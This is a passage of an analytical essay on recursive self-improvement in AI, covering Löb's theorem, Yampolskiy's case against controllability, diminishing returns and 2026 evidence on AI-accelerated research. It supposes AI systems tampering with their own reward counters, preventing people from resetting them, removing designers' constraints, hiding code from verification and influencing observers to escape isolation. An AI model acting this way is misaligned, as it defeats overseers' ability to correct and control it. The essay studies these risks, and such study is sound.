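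Current language models have trouble checking even their own answers. In experiments reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, models that revised their answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often made the reasoning worse. Systems that do better, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, depend on external benchmarks and human-designed criteria. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers still had to check AI-written code line by line because too often it did not work.

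### Trusting a successor that relies on the same proofs

Proofs seem to avoid this difficulty, since a simple program can check a proof that only a very capable one could find. But a machine that relies on proofs must also decide whether to trust a successor that relies on them, and here it runs into Löb's theorem. Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and can reason about its own proofs. The theorem holds for any statement φ:

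If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement. Yampolskiy notes a consequence, that a system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. Soundness covers every statement, including 0 = 1, so a system T that asserted its own soundness would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By the theorem, T would then also prove 0 = 1.

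Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show what this means for a machine similar to Schmidhuber's. The machine uses T to check its rewrites, and is considering a successor that will take an action only if T proves that the action is at least as good as some safe default. The machine cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't yet know what they will be. It needs to prove in general that whenever T proves an action is at least as good as the default, the action really is. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle only if it also proves that every possible action is at least as good as the default, including disastrous ones. If T proves only true things, it cannot prove that, so the machine rejects the successor even if the rewrite is obviously safe.

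The Gödel machine must also prove that switching is strictly better than continuing as it is. If its axioms were inconsistent, its present proof checker could approve any action, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that their method of justifying rewrites does not carry over to Gödel machines.

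Some constructions partly overcome this obstacle. One uses a stack of theories, each able to prove the one below it sound. A machine that starts at level seven can approve a successor at level six, but after seven rewrites it reaches the bottom. Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising construction, an infinite sequence in which each theory can prove the next sound for a restricted class of statements, such as the statement that, at every time t, the system has not destroyed the world. This permits any number of rewrites, but only for goals that fit the restricted form.

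*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the rules for belief and knowledge so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. A machine that accepts statistical evidence does not need to prove its successor sound, but it cannot be certain that the successor is sound.

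Too much trust causes the opposite problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose a machine's only goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. It reasons that it can leave the job to its next version, which will either press the button or have an argument that a later version will. Every version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Yampolskiy counts this as another obstacle to self-improvement because he assumes that postponing a change does no harm. In practice, a machine that delays a useful improvement usually loses the benefit in the meantime. Löb's theorem can also prevent the paradox, since, as Fallenstein and Soares point out, a machine that cannot prove its successors trustworthy will press the button itself.

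### Stalling and drifting

A system that requires proof before changing itself stops improving when it cannot find one, but its goals stay the same. A system that relies on tests can keep improving, but its goals may change in ways the tests do not detect. Yampolskiy lists both failures as obstacles to recursive self-improvement, but undetected goal changes would not necessarily stop it and are much worse for safety.

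Yampolskiy worries that errors will accumulate as a system rewrites itself. Bugs that don't affect performance are hard to detect, so they can pass from one generation to the next, like mutations, until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors. If each generation had an independent 1% chance of adding an error, and no errors were repaired, the chance of having at least one after 100 generations would be 63%. Later generations might, however, find and repair old errors.

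A bug that lowers test scores is relatively easy to find, and if nobody can fix it, improvement stalls. The more dangerous bugs are in the evaluator, where they affect every later decision, or in goals that the tests do not cover. Zhang and colleagues discuss a modern form of error accumulation called model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. This mainly makes the models worse, so it is one of the failures that stop improvement.

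A system might also alter itself to obtain reward without doing its job, which researchers call wireheading. Yampolskiy cites Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's "Simpleton Gambit", in which an agent accepts a harmful change to itself in return for a high enough reward. He concludes that self-improving machines above a certain level of ability will wirehead.

Whether a self-improving system would tamper with its own measure of success depends on how it evaluates its options. Imagine a delivery robot with a counter that records each parcel it delivers. If the robot chooses whatever it predicts will produce the highest reading, it will rewrite the counter as soon as it can. If it chooses whatever it predicts will get the most parcels delivered, it has no reason to rewrite the counter, because doing so doesn't deliver any parcels. Even the first robot might keep improving itself so that it could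 prevent people from resetting the counter.

Yampolskiy wants future generations of a self-improving system to work on the same problem as the original. He asks whether this requires leaving some code unchanged, such as the encoded goals and the part that verifies changes. He also warns that a system may treat its designers' constraints as biases and remove them as it becomes more rational. Fixed code could keep a system from deleting its goal, but the meaning of the goal could still change. Suppose the protected goal is to improve patients' health, and a separate module, which the system may rewrite, estimates health from medical records. A new module that gave higher estimates would change what the system pursued, though the goal's wording would stay the same. The designers could protect the module as well, but then they would preserve any mistakes in it.

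A proof of safety applies to particular source code, so every rewrite of the code needs a new proof. Yampolskiy suspects that proving slightly modified code safe will be easier than writing a proof from scratch. This is plausible when a change affects a single routine. But recursive self-improvement in his sense can replace the entire algorithm, and little of the old proof would still apply.

He also suggests that regulating a system's access to outside information might control the speed of RSI. Isolation would slow a system less in mathematics and programming than in subjects that depend on observation.

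Finally, Yampolskiy asks whether people could pause the self-improvement at any point. Ideally, the seed AI would improve itself to a certain level of intelligence and then wait for instructions. But that requires a reliable measure of intelligence, which raises the problem of testing again. A limit on computing time or on the number of rewrites would be easier to enforce from outside, but nobody would know in advance how capable the system would be by then.

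### Yampolskiy's later case against control

In 2015 Yampolskiy treated these as research questions. By 2024, when he published the book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he had come to believe that people cannot control advanced AI. In the article *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, he and a co-author argue that the control problem has no solution if AI systems can improve themselves recursively. Control would require people to explain and predict a system's choices, and to verify both the explanations and the predictions.

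Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. In his interview, Yampolskiy compared permanent control to a perpetual-motion machine because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more. He argued that formal verification never reaches complete certainty, and that a self-modifying system can store some of its code elsewhere, where a proof about the rest does not cover it. He added that an existential risk allows no second chance. In 2015 he had used perpetual motion as an argument against RSI, but in the interview he took self-modification for granted and used the comparison to argue that permanent control is impossible.

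He repeated the comparison in September 2026 on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), and said it had taken him almost a decade to reach this view. He now thinks isolation only gains time, because anyone who observes the system gives it a way to influence people, and it may already be dangerous during testing. He also wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, since he no longer considers a pause enough, and would use narrow systems for specific problems such as diseases.

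A serious objection is that he sets the standard for control too high. People may keep control even if nobody can guarantee perfect safety forever. Most bugs are not catastrophic, and long-term safety does not require zero risk. A constant 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year adds up to about 10% over a century and approaches certainty in the long run. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The impossibility theorems leave room for this kind of control, since Moser and colleagues rule out only evaluators that are both sound and complete. People could reject every successor they cannot verify and accept slower progress. The theorems also do not apply to evaluators that consult a human.

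Yampolskiy can reply that there is no reason to expect the risk to fall while the system keeps becoming more capable. A sound evaluator would also need a formal definition of safety, and nobody has one for a system that acts in the world. Conitzer (2026) warns in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people may stop understanding the process but still approve it because the AI argues that it is safe. He doubts that judges often overrule even a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk, and expects people to find it much harder to disagree with a superhuman system about its successor. He is also sceptical of leaving the problem to AI. If people fully automated AI safety research, building the system that does it would be their last contribution, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of what might go wrong.

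How much the objection matters depends mostly on how fast systems improve and whether people can recover from mistakes. Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects gradual development, with countermeasures at each stage. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable. People can withdraw a bad successor and go back to the previous version if each is only slightly more capable than the last, but they could not undo a mistaken approval if a single rewrite produced a system they were unable to shut down.

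## How far self-improvement could go within the limits

How fast a system could improve itself depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yampolskiy thinks software might succeed where human programmers have so far failed because it can work without sleep, absorb everything people have published, and carry out long sequences of operations, whereas the brain manages only about a hundred in a row. He adds that its owners can copy it instantly and edit its code far faster than anyone can change a person's DNA.

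Most of these advantages let a program do more work without making it a better designer. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) expected that, ten years after the first human-level AI, computers of the same price would run the same software a thousand times as fast as a person thinks. With no change to its design, the software could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Copying and editing matter more for self-improvement because a program, unlike a person, can change a copy of itself, test the copy and delete it if the change fails.

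### Steady gains and shrinking gains

Yampolskiy relies on an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers to claim that improvements would build on each other. If one system, AI₀, can build a slightly more capable one, AI₁, and each successor can do the same, then after enough generations some AIₙ will be superintelligent. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design more intelligent systems.

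If every round brings a gain of 10%, intelligence doubles in about seven rounds and passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th. But suppose the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time. Then the total levels off:

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The first round is the same in both cases, so one successful round of self-improvement is very little evidence of how far the process will go.

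The induction is also over rounds of improvement, regardless of how long each one takes. If each round brings a 10% gain and takes a month, a hundredfold increase takes about four years. If each round takes 10% longer than the last, because the next improvement is harder to find, the same increase takes about 88 years. If each round takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many rounds fit into ten months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth towards such a vertical asymptote is possible only if the time per round falls rapidly towards zero. In practice, experiments and training runs take time, so such growth would eventually have to slow. The same work identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote.

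In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis relies on unsupported assumptions about growth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites a finding that exponential hardware improvements brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but computers' intelligence plainly did not increase that much.

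This is good evidence that more hardware brings diminishing returns, but the proportionality thesis concerns better designers. Whether growth is linear also depends on the scale. On the usual chess scale, a player with a 400-point rating lead can expect to score about ten times as much as the weaker player, and one with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. Linear growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in the ratio of expected scores.

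Yampolskiy reports earlier work by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguished three trajectories for self-improvement, which he called "fizzle", "combust" and "explode". Yudkowsky also considered a system that gets only logarithmic returns when it reinvests its gains, so that the total is log n + log(log n) and so on. If n is a million and the logarithms are to base 2, the terms are about 20, 4.3, 2.1 and 1.1, and then almost nothing, so all the reinvestment adds less than 40% to the first return.

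In the other analysis, a 2008 paper, Hall derived growth at twice the rate of Moore's law. If Moore's law means computing power doubles every two years, this would be a doubling every year, which is fast but not runaway growth. Hall thought an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to work on itself, because it could not compete with a specialist such as Intel. The improvement would then take place across a whole economy and would be indirect RSI.

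### The exchange with Toby Walsh

A year after Yampolskiy posted his paper, the computer scientist Toby Walsh published similar objections. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. Yampolskiy (2017) replied to all six of Walsh's arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* and gave more weight to the possibility of runaway growth. He called the overlap between Walsh's objections and his own a successful replication, but it is weaker evidence than that because both men drew on the same literature.

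Two of Walsh's arguments concern physical limits and computational complexity, but those limits leave present machines a great deal of room to improve. A third is that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years, and that an Intel 286 processor fails at live speech recognition only because it is too slow. But live speech recognition has to keep up with the speaker, so speed is part of the task. A dog with unlimited time might still lack the concepts that chess requires. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) finds Walsh's arguments far from conclusive and replies more convincingly that an AI might develop more powerful mental representations as well as think faster.

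Walsh also sees no reason to treat human intelligence as a tipping point. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever a universal computer can. But this ability isn't unique to human-level intelligence, because a 286 processor with unlimited memory is universal too.

The argument from diminishing returns is more serious. In Walsh's example, each generation improves by half as much as the last. If the first gain is no more than 50%, the system never exceeds twice its original intelligence. A system could therefore keep improving itself forever and still remain close to its original level.

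Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can add up without limit, as in the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. He is right about the mathematics, but the first million terms add up to only about 14.4. If a system's gains had followed this series, with one round of improvement every second since the Big Bang, they would now total about 41 times the first gain. Reaching 100 times would take more than 10⁴³ rounds. Diminishing returns therefore need not produce a ceiling, but growth this slow would look much like one in practice. He adds that a system's discoveries might become more valuable as it improves, so it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish, but he gives no evidence that this is as likely as the alternative.

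Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but a network that recognised speech better was no better at inventing learning algorithms. People invented those algorithms, and they also find it easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general.

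Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligent system is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, so it will improve its successors if improvement is possible. He concedes that this possibility is still speculative and calls the objection "probably the strongest" of the six. Like Good, he starts with a system that already surpasses people. A better researcher also won't necessarily make faster progress, because the remaining problems may become harder more quickly than the researcher improves.

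Yampolskiy mentions Chalmers's worry that the ability to design better software may not correlate with anything else people want to increase. A system could then become better at redesigning itself without becoming better at medicine or physics. Yampolskiy also jokes that there could be "an explosion of funniness", since any ability that did correlate with software design would grow along with it.

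### Would every system end up the same?

Yampolskiy also speculates that self-improving systems that start from different seed AIs will all arrive at the same software architecture, a practical relative of AIXI. He calls this the RSI Convergence Theory. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses unlimited computing power to choose the best action in any environment, so no real computer can run it. Yampolskiy uses the word "theorem" in the heading of this part of his paper, but he offers an intuition and no proof.

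Yampolskiy reasons that if intelligence has a maximum, different systems will eventually reach it by different routes. They will then try to run faster by shortening their code, until they all converge on the smallest program with that level of ability. He accepts that they may not converge if intelligence has no maximum, or if several programs of the same minimum length are equally intelligent. Systems that specialise in different environments would not converge either.

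Another weakness of the argument is that shorter programs are often slower. A very short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would never finish choosing its first move. Practical chess programs are much longer because they contain methods for avoiding most of that work. A system improving its own speed would therefore often lengthen its code, and the best program would depend on the hardware. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job, so a system that had found it might keep searching for a shorter one.

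Yampolskiy infers that convergence would produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agent that controls everything. But systems with the same architecture can still have opposing goals. Two copies of the same chess program try to beat each other when they play on opposite sides. AIXI pursues whatever reward it receives, so two AIXI agents with different sources of reward could work against each other. To form a singleton, the systems would also need compatible goals, a way to coordinate, and enough combined power to prevail over everyone else.

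Yampolskiy also suggests that converged systems in distant parts of the universe could cooperate without communicating, since each could simulate the other perfectly. But a perfect simulation requires the other system's data and circumstances as well as its code. He further suggests that humanity is slowly approaching the same architecture and could discover its own ultimate purpose by studying it. This again assumes that an architecture determines the goals of whatever has it.

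### The bootstrap fallacy

For decades, attempts to build self-improving programs supported the sceptics. Hall says researchers came to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". The best-known examples are AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko could also revise the rules of thumb that guided its search. Both worked well at first and then stopped making progress. Genetic programming later stalled in a similar way, because the search became too large as the programs grew more complex.

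Hall accepts this evidence about the programs researchers had built, but rejects the generalisation to all possible programs. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, and by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. He finds the scientific community the most persuasive example. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans and often cannot escape their own assumptions, but the community can replace those assumptions and has no obvious upper limit on what it can learn. If engineers can build a machine that matches a scientist, they can build a community of such machines.

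The example shows that a group can overcome the limits of its members, but not that a closed group of programs could do so, since science has also depended on new instruments and observations. Hall concluded that self-improvement without limit would require many AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than people feared. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming was one of the first professional skills that language models acquired, so AI began contributing to its own development much earlier than he expected.

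### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the system keeps an archive of self-modified agents and checks them against coding benchmarks. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and the program that connects the model to its tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, and that agent edits its own code. If the new version still works, it joins the archive even when it scores lower than its parent, because a later round may improve it.

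The developers, from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, reported that 80 rounds raised the score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The scores rose less in another experiment, in which the original agent made all the edits, so improvements to the agents could not improve the editing.

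That comparison is the best evidence in this line of work that a system's ability to improve itself can grow, which is the weaker condition in Yampolskiy's definition. It is also a small case where Walsh's objection fails, because editing an agent is a programming task. The edits were direct RSI, since the agents made them. But people supplied the language model, the benchmarks and the rules for managing the archive, and none of these changed. The process could improve how the agent used its model but not the model itself, so it falls well short of Yampolskiy's third level.

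In their July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues found that most describe something more limited, which they call bounded self-refinement. A system improves against a fixed external evaluator, and the procedure for improving it stays the same. In one example, a company repeatedly trained a model on people's preferences. The model kept what it had learned, but the process accumulated no knowledge of how to run the next round of training, a failure Chen and colleagues call "scientific amnesia". On a benchmark of reusable written procedures for agents, procedures written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

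The survey's closest example to a full loop is A-Evolve-Training. It managed the later training of a 30-billion-parameter language model over several weeks and four rounds. Without human help, it proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the training runs and decided which results to keep. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of about 4,000. The system also detected that its internal score was rising without affecting the external one, and began to penalize candidates for such rises. This change improved how it searched for improvements, but only within an objective and a range of options that people had chosen.

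### The pace of AI research in 2026

The evidence about a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not rule out a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

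The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. This is indirect RSI, because people and models share the work. It meets the weaker condition, since the company and its models together have become better at producing better models. One doubling doesn't establish that the rate will keep rising, because a single useful tool might have the same effect.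 Outsiders cannot fully examine the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Whether the rate rises further depends partly on computing power. If half the time in each round goes on training runs that AI cannot shorten, doing everything else instantly would only double the speed. Chen and colleagues discuss a study by Whitfill and Wu, who used data from four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024 to test whether researchers' work can replace computing power. It can in one of their models, so better AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips, but it cannot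 in the model that accounts for the scale of the largest training runs.

Choosing experiments better could loosen this constraint by wasting fewer runs. Someone would still have to decide which problems are worth studying, which is the bottleneck Chen and colleagues identify.

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but doubts that this will lead to an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple model of a self-sustaining loop, a 10% improvement leads to another 10% in the next generation. With feedback a fifth to a tenth as strong, the first 10% would lead to a further 1% or 2%, then a fraction of a percent, for a total of only 11% to 12.5%.

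Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment six weeks later is evidence against that. His main argument could still be right. He points out that maintaining the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. AI may therefore have doubled the speed of research at a company with a growing supply of chips and money, yet be unable to maintain that speed if the supply stopped growing.
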